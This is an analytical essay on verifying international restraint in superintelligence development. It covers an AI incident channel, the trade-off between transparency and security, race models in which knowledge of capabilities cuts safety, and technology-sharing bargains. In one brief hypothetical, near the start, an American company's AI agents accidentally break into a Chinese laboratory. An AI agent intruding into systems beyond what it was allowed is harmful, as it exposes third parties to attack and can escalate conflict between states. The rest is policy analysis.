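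The United States and China announced on 25 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An expansionist government would also take part, since it would give up little by talking and might learn something.

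The incident channel could still be useful because it does not depend on good intent. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory by accident, both governments would want to prevent a war over it, even if each hoped to dominate the other. A prompt warning through the channel, with technical details the victim could check against its own records, would be more convincing than a denial after the victim complained.

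### Openness and its price

Outsiders can read most of these signals only if the developer lets them see inside. Katzke and Futerman discuss what *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, calls the transparency-security trade-off. The openness that proves a state is keeping an agreement can also endanger that state. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why states rarely agree to limit arms even though arms races are expensive.

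States that accept arms inspections worry mainly that an inspector will learn military secrets. AI developers also have to worry about thieves and saboteurs. A list of a company's data centers and safeguards would reassure a rival, but it would also help someone steal a model or spoil its training. Anthropic gives similar reasons for using evaluators instead of publishing everything. Some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

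Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is sprinting. Satellite photographs would catch 30% of sprints, and an inspector inside the data centers would catch 80%. If neither method ever gives a false alarm, finding no sign of a sprint in the photographs lowers the government's estimate to 23%, while finding none in an inspection lowers it to 8%. But the rival may refuse the inspection because it fears that the inspector will pass its secrets to an attacker, and refusing would make it look more suspicious even though its reason was defensive.

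Gorbachev faced the same problem. In November 1988 he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union spent over twice as much as the United States on military needs, and that publishing the figures would ruin his new foreign policy. He sincerely wanted to reassure the West, but he kept secret some of the facts that would have let it judge his military cuts.

Katzke and Futerman accept that control of AI in general would probably fail, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, but they are optimistic about control of superintelligence. They think a project to build it would be easier to distinguish because it would need the largest data centers. They also think inspections would reveal less about a state's army and economy, because neither would depend on superintelligence yet. States could further reduce the risk of revealing military secrets by separating the computers that train superintelligence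 from those that run military AI.

Rivals can already see large data centers from space, so a developer reveals little more by letting them be monitored. *The Manhattan Trap* proposes adding whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips, so that each might catch what the others miss. It argues that imperfect verification would be enough, though that depends on payoffs nobody has measured.

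The paper's optimistic conclusion also depends on how developers build AI. As the paper concedes, control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. A large data center can also serve ordinary customers, so an inspector would still need to see some of what its computers were doing.

Developers can reduce the trade-off between reassuring others and helping attackers by choosing what to disclose and when. While testing its defenses, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. After OpenAI reported the flaw, the Brotli project published a record of it and released updated versions. Disclosing a flaw after it is repaired reassures others and gives attackers little to use, but outsiders have to wait for the disclosure and need someone to confirm that the repair works.

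### When knowing more makes rivals less careful

Openness can be dangerous even if no thief or saboteur benefits from it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows this with a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gives up some of its capability to make its system safer, and the team with the most capability left wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its system causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams.

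If two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by $\Delta$, the leader chooses a safety level of

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

If the leading team chose a higher level of safety, the other team would cut its own safety and overtake it. With enmity at its maximum of 1, a leader ahead by 0.5 accepts a 50% risk of disaster, and a leader ahead by 0.1 accepts a 90% risk.

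Ignorance makes these teams more careful. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 50%. If both know everything, the winner's safety averages 33%, which raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. Only a team that knows its rival is just behind can be sure that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

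In this model, even a tiny lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager instead assume that a lead makes victory more likely but not certain. Public knowledge of capabilities then leads rivals that are close together to cut safety, but gives rivals that are far apart less reason to, because cutting it would hardly change who wins. In the 2024 model, a race is also usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive.

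The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 fits the first effect, because people cited the news that China was close behind as a reason to go faster. American companies are closer in capability to one another than to Chinese companies, so sharing detailed information about their capabilities with each other might do more harm.

These models concern what teams know about each other's capabilities. They assume that teams already know what their rivals want, so they give no reason to withhold evidence of good intent. If such evidence lowers the enmity between teams, it makes them safer. In the example above, halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67% to 42% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and from 50% to zero when no team knows any, including its own. A developer that wants to reassure its rivals should therefore show them how it handles failed tests and dangerous models, and be more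 careful about revealing how close it is to the next breakthrough. This is difficult in practice, because a report on a model's dangers also shows what the model can do.

Rivals might also share technology to prevent a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, describes a deal in which the leader gives the laggard some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out, but it would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its promise.

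Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. A leader cannot easily hide its best discoveries while selling products based on them. But when first place is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. They compare the bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building a bomb. Sharing a discovery reduces the leader's lead, which would hurt an expansionist more than a security seeker.

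### Activity and intent

An inspector with the right access could confirm how many chips a developer has, whether a training run has stopped, which tests a model failed and what happened next. The inspector couldn't confirm that the developer would stop again if it had more to gain, or under its next chief executive. Inspecting the known sites also can't rule out a hidden one.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that states may need verification mostly to create some initial trust, which would then grow as each side saw the other comply. In their view, two rational states that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat. But this assumes that both prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. An expansionist state that is waiting for a better opportunity will comply until then, and its record of compliance will make the other side less watchful.

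Verification may be more useful for reducing the importance of intent than for proving it. If a rival would need nine months to turn a permitted project into one that gives it a decisive advantage, and inspectors would notice within two, other developers would have at least seven months to respond, even if they had misjudged the rival's intentions. If the same change took six weeks, they could learn of it too late, so they would have to rely on their judgment of those intentions.
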